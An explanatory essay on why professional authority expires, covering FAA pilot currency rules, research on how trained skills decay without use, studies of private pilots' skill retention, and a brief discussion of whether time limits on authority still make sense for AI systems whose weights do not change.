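# Skill Decay and the Case for Letting Professional Authority Expire, in People and in AI Systems

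## What it means for professional authority to expire

In some skilled and dangerous work, people may practise only if they hold a licence and have done the work, or passed a check on it, within a set period. The second requirement is called a recency rule. Aviation has many such rules, and health care has some. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia* reviews the research behind Australia's health care rules. The usual explanation for recency rules is that people lose skills they do not use. AI systems now do work that once needed a trained person, but they do not lose skills in that way, which raises the questions of what a time limit on authority is for and which parts of the case for it depend on human memory.

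Suppose a private pilot in the United States has not flown for four months. The pilot holds a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil flying, and has current medical papers. Last summer the pilot also had a flight review, a session with an instructor that is due every two years. The pilot may fly alone today but may not take a friend along. eCFR's *Recent flight experience*, a section of the US government's online edition of federal regulations, requires a pilot in command who carries other people to have made three takeoffs and three landings in the preceding 90 days, at the controls, in the same category and class of aircraft. Nothing the pilot did before the four-month break still counts. After taking off and landing three times alone in daylight, the pilot may carry the friend. No examiner watches, and the rule sets no standard for how good the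 landings must be.

The FAA issues pilot certificates without an expiration date. Under eCFR's *Duration of pilot and instructor certificates and privileges*, they remain valid unless the holder surrenders them or the agency suspends or revokes them. The general provisions in eCFR's *Part 61* treat "validity" and "currency" as separate conditions, and a pilot must meet both to use a certificate.

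### Ability, evidence and permission

The pilot's situation involves three separate things: what the pilot can do in the airplane today, what anyone knows about that ability, and what the law allows. After four months, the pilot's ability has probably slipped somewhat, though nobody has measured it. The evidence of it (a test passed some years ago, a logbook, a last landing in the spring) is now four months older. Permission to carry the friend ended on a single day, when the old landings fell outside the 90-day window, although the pilot was hardly worse that day than the day before.

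LeRoy Cook, who has given flight reviews since they began in 1973, writes in the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association's *50 years of flight reviews* that the plastic card in a pilot's wallet only means that the holder satisfied the requirements "on a particular day". Any claim that the pilot still meets them after that day is an inference.

Professionals can also keep their authority despite new evidence of poor skill. Cook explains that a pilot who flies badly in a flight review may keep flying as long as the previous review has not expired. That permission lasts until the end of the month in which the previous review runs out. The instructor can record that training took place but not that the pilot failed. The FAA's *Currency Requirements and Guidance for the Flight Review and Instrument Proficiency Check* (2024), an advisory circular for private flyers and their instructors, confirms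 that the regulation has no provision for failing a flight review.

Pilots distinguish between being current, which means meeting the recency rule, and being proficient, which means being able to do the task to standard. "You can be current without being proficient," says Kellie Rittenhouse, director of aviation at a company that manages business aircraft, in Business Aviation Insider's *How Bizav Operators Support Pilot Proficiency* (2026). Rittenhouse gives the example of a pilot who goes out after dark to collect the required number of takeoffs and landings, without the busy airspace, weather or unfamiliar airport that a real night flight may involve. The FAA circular notes that a pilot may have met the rule entirely in light winds on long runways, and that landings in a Cessna 152 count towards carrying people in a Cessna 172, a different model of the same class. The circular therefore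 advises pilots to treat the legal figures as minimums and to plan their own practice beyond them.

Rittenhouse describes proficiency in terms of how comfortable the pilot is in a situation. That seems too soft, since a pilot can feel comfortable and fly badly. AOPA's *Currency vs. Proficiency* prefers the dictionary sense, "fully competent", and adds that a proficient pilot has most likely met the currency requirements too. But a pilot with thousands of hours may land perfectly well after four months away and still not be current. A recency rule will always pass some people who are not proficient and stop some who are.

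### Lapse and revocation

The four-month pilot's authority lapsed. It ended, or was suspended, automatically because a period ran out. Nobody found the pilot at fault, and the FAA opened no file. Cook notes that there is no penalty for missing the date of a flight review, and that some pilots miss it on purpose. They book the review for the first morning of the following month, which moves their later deadlines back a month.

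Revoking authority requires someone to decide, on evidence about a particular holder, to withdraw it. In American aviation, under the U.S. Code, the head of the FAA may revoke a certificate after a reexamination or other investigation, on deciding that safety and the public interest require it. The agency must first tell the holder its reasons and, except in an emergency, hear the holder's answer. The holder can then appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate federal body, and after that to a court. An appeal normally puts the order on hold, so the pilot may keep flying until the Board decides, which it must do within 60 days. In an emergency, the order takes effect at once, and the holder can ask the Board to review, within days, whether the emergency is real.

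The same statute lets the agency suspend a certificate by order. A pilot whose 90 days have run out has no such order to appeal. Even a short suspension therefore belongs with revocation rather than lapse, because it rests on a decision and evidence.

A pilot facing revocation keeps the authority until the regulator acts, while a pilot whose authority has lapsed must act to get it back. A regulator that could only revoke would have to find out which pilots had gone rusty. It could not call them all in to check, because the law requires it to give each one a reasonable basis, described in detail, before a reexamination. A lapse needs no such basis, so the regulator doesn't have to find the rusty pilots or justify checking them, but it burdens pilots who would have done fine.

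Whether a certificate expires or stays valid while its privileges are suspended matters less than it sounds. In aviation, a temporary pilot certificate, which covers the wait for the permanent one, expires after at most 120 days under eCFR's *Temporary certificate*. Flight instructors' certificates also used to expire, 24 calendar months after issue or renewal. The FAA's *Removal of Expiration Date on a Flight Instructor Certificate* (2024) removed the date from certificates issued from December 1, 2024, and turned the old renewal requirements into recent-experience requirements, which instructors must still meet every 24 months. Three people who commented on the proposal objected that the change made no practical difference, since an instructor who misses the deadline may not teach under either version. The agency agreed that such an instructor may not teach, but defended the change because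 it treats instructors like other certificate holders and saves the agency and the industry an estimated $5.6 million over five years.

The commenters had a point, because the old and new rules have the same effect on the first day after a missed deadline. The reform does help late instructors by giving them three months to regain the privilege with a refresher course, where before they had to pass a full practical test. But the FAA could have added this easier route back and still kept the expiration date on the certificate.

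### The four parts of a time limit

Any time limit on professional authority specifies how long the authority lasts, what restarts that period, what the holder loses when it ends, and how the holder can regain what was lost. Two limits with the same number of months can differ in the other three respects.

Expiry rules set where the count starts as well as how long the period lasts. For carrying passengers, the pilot counts back 90 days from the flight. The flight review is counted in whole calendar months, so delaying it by one day, into the next month, can extend the expiry date by a month. The period can also differ between pilots. A special rule for the Robinson R-22, a small helicopter, requires another review after 12 months for pilots who qualified through training and an instructor's endorsement and have not yet flown 200 hours in helicopters, including 50 in the R-22.

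The evidence an expiry rule collects depends on what the holder must do to stay current. A requirement of three landings measures activity, since three poor landings count as much as three good ones. A flight review puts a second person in the cockpit, who must be satisfied before signing. Instructors have several options, including taking a refresher course or showing that at least 80 percent of the applicants they put forward for practical tests in the past 24 months passed. The course shows attendance, while the pass rate gives indirect evidence about their teaching. Either keeps an instructor current without anyone watching the instructor fly. The FAA nevertheless told one commenter that the recent-experience requirement "ensures instructional proficiency", a much stronger claim than it makes in its circular about the pilots' minimums.

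The loss of authority can be narrow or wide. The four-month pilot loses only the right to carry passengers and may still fly alone, which puts only the pilot and people on the ground at risk. A pilot without recent practice in flying by instruments may not fly in cloud but can still fly in clear weather. A pilot who has missed a flight review may not act as pilot in command at all, even in an otherwise empty airplane.

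The process for restoring authority has to fit what was lost, or the holder may be unable to regain it. A rule that barred people who had not flown from all flying would leave them no way to practise, so the passenger rule expressly lets pilots fly without passengers in order to meet it. A pilot whose flight review has lapsed needs more help. Cook suggests having someone else fly the airplane to the instructor, having the instructor come to the airplane, or using the instructor's own. Restoration can also become harder as the gap grows. A pilot who falls behind on instrument practice can catch up by doing the missing tasks, but once the shortfall has lasted more than six months, the pilot needs a proficiency check with an examiner, an instructor or another authorized person. The three months' grace for instructors works in the same way. Such stepped rules make sense if we should presume less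 about what people can still do the longer they stay away.

### Forgetting, and systems that do not forget

Such rules guard against skill decay, which *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur and colleagues, 1998) defines as the loss of trained or acquired skills, or knowledge, after periods of nonuse. The retention interval is the time between the end of training, or the last use, and the next test. If the four-month pilot were tested now, the interval would be four months.

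Skills decay without practice, but usually only in part. In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, beginners who repeated a suturing task after a year took a median of six minutes longer than at the end of their training and made 13 more errors, but they kept about three quarters of the speed they had gained. There is little doubt about the direction of the effect. Earlier reviews agreed that longer gaps go with greater losses, but according to *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis of 457 reports on skills with a physical component, those reviews relied on a modest number of studies, most of them with short retention intervals. This leaves a gap in the evidence for rules that make authority expire after months or years.

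An AI model does not decay in this sense. A model like those behind today's chatbots and software agents consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that combines them with an input to produce an output. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly to improve the outputs. The developer then saves them to a file, which ordinary use reads but does not change. If nobody runs the model for four months, the weights stay exactly the same, which the developer can check by comparing the file with a copy. Further training would change them, but a person or a program has to start it. However, people use the model as part of a deployed system, which also includes its instructions, the tools it can operate, any memory it keeps between tasks, its data sources and the software that serves it to users. Any of these can change overnight while the weights stay the same.

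The pilot's case does not carry over unchanged to a system that does not forget, but such a system may still need a time limit on its authority. Testing it once and letting its authority stand until someone finds grounds to revoke it assumes that forgetting was the only reason for the limit and that the system in use is still the one that was tested. Neither assumption is obviously true. Cook's plastic card would record one day's performance even if pilots forgot nothing. A hospital that tested an AI system in January may by May be running the same weights with new instructions and tools, on patients unlike those in the test.

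## How trained skills fade without use

To measure how fast a skill fades, researchers train people to some level, keep them away from the task for a while and then test them again. The first psychologists to try this experimented on themselves. Swift practised typing for 50 days, stopped for a little over two years and then retrained for 11 days. Hill, who had learned to type in five months of daily practice, took the test again after 25 years and once more after 50, when over 80 years old. In the doctoral dissertation *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, Tatel (2023) concludes that the typists and jugglers in these early experiments usually returned below the level at which they had stopped, but regained it in less time than they had first needed to reach it.

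### Putting a number on the loss

Later studies test groups, and their scores do not compare directly. One study counts errors in a row of stitches, another the seconds a recruit takes to strip a rifle. Reviewers therefore convert each result into a standardized mean difference, usually written d:

d = (mean score at the retest − mean score at the end of training) ÷ pooled standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. The pooled standard deviation combines the spread at the two tests. When the same number of people take both, it is the square root of the average of the two squared standard deviations. Suppose a group averages 80 points at the end of training, with a standard deviation of 9, and 72 points three months later, with a standard deviation of 11. The pooled standard deviation is about 10, so the drop of 8 points gives a d of about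 −0.8. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 81 percent of the group scored higher at the end of training than the group's average three months later. When lower scores are better, as with error counts or completion times, reviewers reverse the sign so that a negative d always means a loss.

The size of d depends on how much the trainees' scores vary. A loss of eight points gives a d of −0.8 if the standard deviation is 10 points, but −1.6 if it is 5. Some courses keep everyone practising until they reach the same score, which leaves no spread at the end of training, so for those studies Tatel had to use the spread at the retest. Nor does d measure whether trainees can still do the job. After a d of −0.8, everyone in the group could still be competent, or nobody, depending on how far above the required level they finished training.

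### The expected curve and the 1998 estimates

Psychologists usually draw forgetting as a curve that falls steeply at first and then flattens. The curve comes from the work of Hermann Ebbinghaus, who in the 1880s memorized lists of nonsense syllables and measured how much work he saved when he relearned them after gaps of up to a month. Most of the forgetting happened within the first day.

Hands-on skills do not always follow this pattern. *The Doing* (Gawron, 2019) reviews several decades of laboratory, military and aviation studies. In one study, people kept their skill at tracking a moving target with a control almost intact through the fourteenth month, then slipped. In another, which simulated a launch into orbit, people's continuous control of the vehicle held up fairly well for three months, but their performance of the procedures had degraded badly after one month.

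The 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues pooled 189 data points from 53 articles. Its best-known result is that skill loss ranges from almost none immediately after training to about 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year. Tatel's table of the meta-analysis's results, which has 178 data points, lists the loss after more than a year as 1.27.

Between those two ends, the average loss did not rise steadily with time. It was 1.01 for gaps of one to seven days, 1.52 for gaps in the second week, 0.65 for gaps of one to three months, and 1.39 for gaps of three to six months. This is probably because each group of studies tested different tasks, since skills do not come back by themselves after a month. Just over half the data points came from gaps of a week or less, and only three from gaps of more than a year.

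Tatel repeated the calculation on studies from the same period but included only procedural skills, which are learned actions that end in a physical movement. The estimated loss of accuracy in the first week fell from about one standard deviation to 0.13. Tatel suspects that the original figure came largely from artificial tasks such as memorizing syllables. For gaps of more than a year, the estimated loss was 2.51 standard deviations, though this was based on only seven data points. Anyone who used the 1998 table to schedule retraining for a hands-on skill would therefore have overestimated the loss in the first week and perhaps underestimated it after a year.

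### Loss per month in the largest meta-analysis

Tatel and Phillip Ackerman, who supervised the dissertation, turned it into *Procedural skill retention and decay*, the 2025 meta-analysis mentioned in the previous section. The search had produced 20,379 sources, of which 457 met the criteria, and the published version takes 1,344 effects from those 457. Tatel and Ackerman used meta-regression instead of sorting the gaps into groups. This method fits a line through all the effects, with the length of the gap on the horizontal axis, and gives more weight to the more precise results. They fitted separate lines for accuracy, speed and mixed measures that combine the two. In the dissertation, more than 80 percent of the mixed results came from medical and dental tasks.

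Without regular use, accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month, and speed and mixed performance by 0.06. Chance could explain the difference between these rates. The following table gives the losses the dissertation's lines predict for four gaps in use. The percentile in parentheses shows where the average trainee would then rank among the group's scores at the end of training, if scores follow a bell curve with the same spread at both tests.

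| Time since training | Accuracy | Speed | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | −0.48 (32nd) | −0.33 (37th) | −0.77 (22nd) |
| 6 months | −0.72 (24th) | −0.52 (30th) | −0.96 (17th) |
| 12 months | −1.18 (12th) | −0.90 (18th) | −1.33 (9th) |
| 24 months | −2.12 (2nd) | −1.66 (5th) | −2.07 (2nd) |

After a year, the average trainee would be about as accurate as someone near the bottom of the class was at the end of the course. Whether that is dangerous depends on how accurate those weaker trainees were.

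The share of a trained skill that people keep depends on how much they gained as well as how much they lost. In the dissertation, training improved accuracy by 1.49 standard deviations on average, speed by 1.89 and mixed performance by 2.47. On the accuracy line, the loss starts at 0.25 and grows by just under 0.08 a month, so it reaches 0.75, about half the gain, after a little more than six months. In the published article, people lose half the gain after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 months for speed and 11 months for mixed measures.

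The two ways of counting can rank the same skills differently. At 12 months, mixed performance has fallen by more standard deviations than accuracy, but people keep about 46 percent of their training gain in mixed performance, compared with 20 percent in accuracy, because they had gained so much more in mixed performance. Tatel advises taking these percentages "with somewhat of a grain of salt", since the three kinds of measure come from different tasks. Single studies also differ widely from the average. After a year, the beginners in suturing from the previous section still had about three quarters of their gain in speed, compared with about half on the average line.

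### What a straight line hides

A constant monthly rate is easy to use, but it cannot be right for very short or very long gaps. At zero months, before any skill could have faded, the lines already show a loss of 0.25 for accuracy, 0.14 for speed and 0.58 for mixed measures. These starting values probably include the steep early loss. For mixed measures, that first drop is as large as the next nine months of decline, and the rate of 0.06 a month leaves it out.

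At the other end, the line predicts that accuracy will have fallen by 2.12 standard deviations after two years, although training had raised it by only 1.49. If that were right, the average trainee would be less accurate than before the course. The dissertation's table of remaining gains stops at 15 months for accuracy, when about 5 percent of the gain is left. The true curve must flatten somewhere, and the early typists' faster relearning suggests that some of what people learn lasts much longer than 15 months.

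Tatel tried fitting curves as well as straight lines. The curves fitted no better for speed and mixed measures. They fitted better for accuracy, but Tatel rejected them because they rose in places, as if people could regain a skill without using it. Rejecting them was sensible, but it does little to support the dissertation's conclusion that procedural skills decline "as a linear function" of time. The data include too few long gaps to settle the shape of the decline. Of the 493 gaps in the main analysis, 44 percent were shorter than a week and only 14 were longer than a year. Tatel left out two gaps, of five and ten years, because they would have changed the slope of the line.

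Accuracy declined more slowly in studies from theses, technical reports and conference papers than in those from journal articles and book chapters. The difference, 0.09 standard deviations a month, is larger than the average rate of decline. Tatel does not think publication bias changed the results much, partly because the unpublished studies showed larger losses overall. For planning by the monthly rate, however, the speed of decline matters more than the overall size of the loss.

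The shape of skill loss matters to training planners. *Skill Acquisition and Retention in Training*, a study by Australia's defence science organization for army ammunition planning, found that the way a model represents learning and loss greatly changes its results. An army that assumes a steep early drop will schedule refreshers soon after the course, while one that assumes a steady decline has no such reason to schedule them early.

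An earlier meta-analysis by Wang, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, found no clear linear relationship between loss and time. It covered 111 effects from 35 manuscripts on the kind of training employers give. The average loss was 0.38 standard deviations. Loss was only 0.08 within the first day, and for longer gaps it ranged from 0.24 to 0.84 without rising steadily. But in Wang's regression, which accounted for several influences at once, longer gaps were associated with greater loss.

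The two meta-analyses conflict less than they seem. According to Tatel, none of Wang's data points had a gap of more than 180 days. At 0.08 standard deviations a month, six months without practice add only about half a standard deviation of decay, and results differ between studies by at least that much. With 111 effects divided among several lengths of gap, differences between tasks could easily hide a real trend. Wang also included skills that involve little physical movement, such as giving a presentation, while Tatel excluded them. Wang's result is a useful warning for a rule that suspends authority after 90 days, because the kind of task may matter more than the number of days over so short a period.

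### What slows the loss

According to three reviews from the 1970s cited by Gawron, performance before a gap is the best predictor of performance after it. One of them, by Prophet, adds that the amount people lose depends mainly on the length of the gap and hardly at all on their starting level. If so, more training keeps people above a given standard for longer because they start higher, not because they decline more slowly. Other experiments in Gawron's review suggest that more training also slows the decline. In simulated space missions, a group trained for 60 trials lost twice as much as one trained for 120. But this advantage may not last. In a tracking experiment, people with eight hours of practice did no better after two years than people with one hour.

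Some courses keep drilling people after they reach the required standard, which psychologists call overlearning. Melnick tested it with 80 students on a balance board. After four weeks, students whose extra practice was twice the amount they had needed to learn the task kept their balance better than those who did no extra practice. An early meta-analysis by Driskell and colleagues, which Tatel cites, found a moderate benefit of 0.63 standard deviations across physical and mental tasks. The 1998 meta-analysis found little sign of a benefit, though 87 percent of its studies did not report enough to show how much overlearning took place. Tatel doubts that overlearning explains much outside simple tasks, because most trainees stop long before a skill becomes automatic. Soldiers who repeatedly drill with their weapons are an exception.

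The kind of task also matters, though the evidence is inconsistent. Accuracy fell 0.11 standard deviations a month faster on artificial laboratory tasks than on real-world tasks. Tatel found no reliable difference between medical, military and sporting skills. Researchers have long expected continuous skills, such as steering, to last better than fixed sequences of steps, such as taking a rifle apart. The 1998 meta-analysis found the opposite, Wang found the expected pattern, and Tatel found that pattern only for mixed measures. Many jobs require both kinds of skill, as when a surgeon adjusts continuously during one part of an operation and follows set steps in another, so the distinction may be of limited use for writing rules.

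Skill at more complex tasks seems to fade more slowly. Both Wang and Tatel found this, and a common explanation is that people have to put more attention and effort into learning such tasks. But the real-world tasks in Tatel's data were also the more complex ones, so the effect of complexity is hard to separate from the effect of being a real-world task. Arthur, Naber and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparison of Individual and Team Skill Acquisition, Retention (Decay), and Reacquisition*, suggest another reason to doubt that complexity slows the fading. A complex task takes longer to test, which gives people more time to relearn the skill while researchers are still measuring how much they have lost.

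The result most relevant to recency rules is that people's accuracy declined 0.06 standard deviations a month more slowly when they had a few chances to use the skill during the gap or had already taken one retest. That difference is large compared with the average decline of 0.08. Mixed measures showed a similar but statistically uncertain pattern, and speed showed none. Only a tenth of the accuracy results came from such studies, and practice was not randomly assigned across them. Still, the result suggests that requiring people to do a task occasionally can preserve some skill, even if nobody grades the attempt. It does not show whether three attempts in 90 days are enough.

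### Tests that retrain, and people who slow down

People can recover a lost skill so quickly that a retest hides the loss. A review quoted by Gawron found that people typically returned to their old level in fewer than half the trials they had first needed to reach it. In one tracking experiment, they recovered by the second or third attempt. In a retest of ten attempts, a trainee might score one standard deviation below the old level on the first, half a standard deviation below on the second, and at the old level on the other eight. The average loss would be only 0.15 standard deviations, even though the first attempt is the one that matters in an emergency.

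Tatel used the first attempt wherever a study reported it, but many studies reported only an average for the whole test. Of the 1,352 effects in the dissertation, 378 showed people doing better after the gap than before it. Most of these came from gaps of a week or less, when the retest may have served as more training, but 122 came from longer gaps. Tatel concludes that the average decay rates may be too low.

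Arthur and colleagues found that a short warm-up can greatly reduce the loss of team skill after a break. They trained 81 students for five hours, over two days, on a computer simulation of a rescue from a burning oil rig. The students worked in teams of three and also practised alone, controlling all the boats, helicopters and workers themselves. They returned an average of 73 days later. Some teams began with a team mission, while in others each member first did a mission alone, which took ten minutes at most. The teams that began with the team mission lost the most team skill, and the two orders differed by 0.71 standard deviations. On the average line for accuracy, a loss of that size would be expected after about six months.

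*Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024) makes a similar point about the choice of measure. In its experiment, 150 people learned four tasks, including two air traffic control simulations, and returned after a month. Different ways of measuring and analysing their performance gave biased estimates of how much skill they had lost, especially once they had begun relearning.

Quick relearning is a nuisance for researchers, but it also means that a lapse need not set the holder back much, since a short supervised session may restore most of the lost skill. Problems arise when someone returns to work without such a session.

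People can also change how they work between the two tests. Someone who feels rusty may slow down and make no more mistakes than before, so a study that counts only errors will find no loss. Someone who hurries may finish faster but make more mistakes. Of the studies Tatel collected, 41 reported both speed and accuracy after more than a week. In these, 16 apparent improvements on one measure came with a loss on the other. A combined score can also hide a loss, because a gain in speed can cancel out a loss in accuracy.

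Instructions probably influence this choice. In Tatel's data, accuracy declined faster, by 0.08 standard deviations a month, in studies where the instructions called for speed, or for both speed and accuracy, than in studies where they called only for accuracy. Instructions are unlikely to make people forget faster. Tatel thinks people more likely struck a different balance between speed and care when they came back. If so, part of the apparent decay in these studies is a change of strategy.

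### From an average rate to one person's deadline

The monthly rates are most useful to those responsible for many recently trained people. A hospital that trains 200 nurses in a procedure they will rarely perform can expect their accuracy to drop noticeably by the third month and much further by the twelfth. It can plan refresher training accordingly and check the forecast against its own tests.

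The rates are much less reliable for predicting how any one procedure will fade. The length of the gap explains only about 14 percent of the differences between studies in accuracy, 5 percent in speed and 15 percent in mixed measures. Even among studies with the same gap, the true average loss in accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 0.65. At 12 months, where the line predicts a loss of 1.18, the true averages of about 95 percent of studies would therefore fall between a loss of about 2.5 and a very slight gain.

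Individuals also differ within each study. Carron and Marteniuk, whose experiment Gawron describes, tested 150 high school students on a balance board before and after a 14-day break. Students with good balance improved over the break and those with poor balance got worse, so an average for all the students would not have described either group.

Even if everyone lost skill at the same rate, people who started at different levels would fall below the required standard at different times. Suppose one person finishes training half a standard deviation above that standard and another finishes one and a half above it. If both follow the average line for accuracy, the first drops below the standard after about three months and the second after about 16. A single time limit would let the first work below standard for a time or stop the second while they were still competent.

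The pilot from the previous section, with a four-month break, is even harder to place on the line because most of these studies follow people from the end of a course, and a pilot may have used the skill for years before the break. Nothing in the data sets the ninetieth day apart, either. The accuracy line drops by less than 0.003 standard deviations between day 90 and day 91.

Setting a retraining deadline for each person would require measuring how that person's skills decay. *Air Traffic Controller Competence Retention and Retention Modelling* (ten Hove, Tillema and Eaglestone) begins to look for suitable measures for military air traffic controllers, because refresher training is expensive and some controllers may not need it. The preliminary study put five controllers through approach-control tasks in a simulator, a large enough sample to try out a way of measuring decay but far too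 small to set anyone's retraining date.

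## How flying skills hold up when pilots stop or let automation fly

In an experiment published in 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly by instruments alone until they were proficient, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and work the controls, at least where they had learned these skills well at the start, but their command of procedure had deteriorated much more. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) lists the procedural skills involved: recalling the steps, keeping track of which ones remain, picturing where the airplane is, doing mental arithmetic and recognizing when something is abnormal. Reviewers such as Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, still rely on the experiment's finding about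 control skills.

If the result also holds for private flying, the pilot from the first section, who has been away for four months, should still handle the airplane fairly well but may miss a radio call or skip a check before landing.

### New private pilots over two years

The FAA later paid for a longer study of private flying. Childs, Spears and Prophet (1983), in *Private Pilot Flight Skill Retention 8, 16, and 24 Months Following Certification*, followed 42 FAA employees, mostly engineers and technicians, who had just earned their certificates through an earlier research project. At 8, 16 and 24 months, an instructor gave them the same flight test they had taken at certification, in a Cessna 172, the type they had trained in. The test covered 29 tasks and lasted about three hours. For each task, the instructor marked several measures as satisfactory or as an error, such as whether the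 airspeed stayed within five knots of the target. Of the 42 pilots, 33 came to the first check, 26 to the second and 21 to the third.

The pilots made errors on about 9 percent of the measures at certification, 38 percent at 16 months and 42 percent at 24 months. By the last check, they had not flown for an average of more than five months.

The pilots had stopped flying at different times, however. Childs and colleagues had planned to compare people who learned over three months with people who learned over six, but other FAA projects gave many of them further training, mostly in instrument flying. The researchers therefore regrouped the pilots by when they had that training. The next table shows how many percentage points each group's error rate rose between checks, with the number of pilots in parentheses.

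| Further training | Certification to 8 months | 8 to 16 months | 16 to 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly before the 8-month check | 5.8 (11) | 21.5 (8) | 4.5 (6) |
| Mostly after the 8-month check | 20.3 (15) | 8.9 (12) | 1.3 (11) |
| None | 26.6 (7) | −1.5 (4) | too few pilots |

Among the pilots who had no further training, nearly all of the decline came in the first eight months. That fits the curve that falls steeply and then flattens, but the evidence comes from only seven pilots at 8 months and four at 16. Each check also gave them three hours of practice, which may have slowed the later decline.

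About 40 hours of instrument lessons protected the early-trained group's skills at the 8-month check, even on tasks the lessons had not included. On nine such tasks, including short-field landings and forced landings, these pilots made fewer errors than those who trained later, and the difference was statistically significant on six. But over the next eight months their error rate rose by 21.5 points, and by the end of the two years both trained groups had lost a little over 30 points. The lessons had postponed the loss by some months, which matters for any rule that counts practice regardless of when it took place.

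### Which tasks suffered most

Childs and colleagues ranked 27 of the tasks by combining the error rate at 24 months with the losses at 16 and 24 months. Landing at an airport without a control tower ranked worst, followed by the circuit before such a landing and landing on a short runway. The engine check before takeoff was retained best. The table gives the percentage of measures that pilots performed correctly on some of the tasks. Slow flight means flying barely fast enough to avoid a stall, in which the wing abruptly loses lift.

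| Task | Certification | 8 months | 16 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing, no control tower | 94 | 68 | 55 | 51 |
| Short-field landing | 90 | 67 | 54 | 51 |
| S-turns across a road | 88 | 54 | 53 | 41 |
| Steep turns | 79 | 54 | 51 | 38 |
| Slow flight | 83 | 62 | 37 | 39 |
| Engine failure in flight | 92 | 88 | 67 | 77 |
| Breaking off a landing (go-around) | 100 | 90 | 85 | 78 |
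| Engine check before takeoff | 100 | 98 | 100 | 94 |

The engine check was the only task pilots did from a written checklist, so they could hardly go wrong as long as they remembered to use it. Practice and difficulty probably explain some of the other differences. Pilots had rated the tasks with the largest losses at 16 months as harder than those with the smallest losses, and had performed them less often, on about 30 percent of their flights compared with about 70 percent.

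Pilots' scores on steep turns, S-turns and slow flight, which depend heavily on handling the airplane, each dropped by more than 40 points. This seems to conflict with the 1971 finding that control skills last. Childs and colleagues argue that the pilots still knew how to move the controls but had lost the sense of what should come next and when. They reviewed the errors for signs of this. At 24 months, every pilot had failed to acknowledge at least one instruction from air traffic control, 70 percent had entered a practice stall incorrectly, and about half had not turned on the carburetor heat after a simulated engine failure.

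These lapses are striking but do not settle the argument. Childs and colleagues give no matching figures for errors of pure control, and they accept that their scoring sheet could not reliably separate the two kinds of error. For example, a pilot who climbs through the assigned altitude may have forgotten the number or levelled off clumsily. These pilots had only about 70 hours of flying when they qualified, and it seems at least as likely that they had never learned to handle the airplane well enough for the skill to last. The 1971 result applies to control skills that pilots have learned well.

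The study's participants were also unusual, because they learned to fly as part of a research project and most flew very little outside it. Childs and colleagues suspect that more committed pilots, who go over their flights in their heads, would have kept more of their skill. The error rates are also of little use for judging accident risk, because flying six knots too slowly counts as one error whether it happens high above open country or just before touchdown.

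### What pilots know and what they think they can do

The FAA employees also repeated a written test at the 8-month check. Their average score fell from 91.5 to 82.2 percent, a smaller decline than in their flying. The written scores did not predict how well they flew. Higher scores went with fewer flight errors, but the correlation was −0.29, which could be due to chance with about 33 pilots. Childs and colleagues were not surprised, because the written test covers general theory and not the steps of particular manoeuvres.

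Pilots with longer careers also forget the theory. In *Retention of Aeronautical Knowledge*, Casner, Heraldez and Jones (2007) gave 60 certificated pilots ten questions from the private pilot test that each had once passed. The pilots averaged 74.8 percent, and 23 percent scored below the pass mark of 70. In another experiment, 18 pilots answered six questions on flying rules and said whether they were certain of each answer. They were often certain of wrong answers, which left them no reason to look up the rule. Many of the wrong answers were stricter than the real rule, so a pilot who followed them would still have flown legally.

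Private pilots decide largely for themselves when to practise, so it matters whether they can judge when they need it. Before and after the 8-month flight check, the FAA employees rated how well they would do, or had done, on each task. Their predictions of overall performance correlated at 0.50 with their actual performance, and their ratings afterwards at 0.69, so they could tell roughly how rusty they were. For single tasks the average correlation was only 0.36, and for some tasks there was none. Childs and colleagues call the pilots' ability to judge specific tasks negligible, which is slightly harsh, but a correlation of 0.36 is of little use to a pilot choosing what to practise.

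Experience does not seem to prevent this loss of skill. Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills* describes a study in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation. The pilots believed they had kept a high level of skill, but they performed all five below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate.

### The 51-hour benchmark

*Irregularity of Flight and Slow-Flight Practice* (2025), a study from Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University in Florida, examined how much private pilots fly. It tracked 90 single-engine airplanes for eight months using the position signals they broadcast. Each airplane belonged to one private pilot without an instrument rating, and all were based around Los Angeles, Phoenix, Houston or Miami, where the weather allows flying all year. Half of the airplanes flew six hours or less in the eight months, and 24 did not fly at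 all.

The researchers also surveyed 126 private pilots recruited through aviation newsletters, forums and a video channel. These pilots reported flying a median of 60 hours a year, far more than the median of nine hours for the tracked airplanes. Pilots who follow flying news probably fly more than others, and some respondents may have exaggerated their hours. Of those surveyed, 89 percent thought they flew enough to stay proficient.

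The researchers consider most of them wrong. They think pilots need to fly 51 hours in eight months, or about 77 hours a year, to keep slow-flight skills from fading quickly, and only five of the 90 airplanes and about a quarter of the survey respondents flew that much.

The figure comes from the 1983 FAA study, where it is roughly the average flying time of the early-trained group in the first eight months (51 hours), not a threshold. The study compared that group with pilots who had flown about five hours. Neither group represents pilots who flew 15 or 30 hours, so the results would fit a threshold almost anywhere between the two averages, or a gradual effect with no threshold. The early-trained group still lost skill, and its error rate rose by 5.8 points. Most of its hours were lessons, which the pilots finished shortly before the check.

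The pilots also differed greatly in experience. Those in the 1983 study had just qualified, while the survey respondents had a median of 813 hours and 20 years of flying. An earlier study by Hollister and colleagues, which Childs and colleagues review, found that private and commercial pilots' performance depended most on how often they had been flying. Total hours also mattered, and each extra hour made more difference for pilots who had few. Someone with 800 hours may well need less practice than someone with 80 to stay at the same level, though neither study measured how much less.

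The final report of the 1983 study ranks slow flight tenth of the 27 tasks for overall loss, although the Embry-Riddle researchers describe it as the skill that suffered most from lack of flying. In the first eight months, the score for slow flight dropped by 21 points, compared with 39 for the accelerated stall, which pilots practise in a turn.

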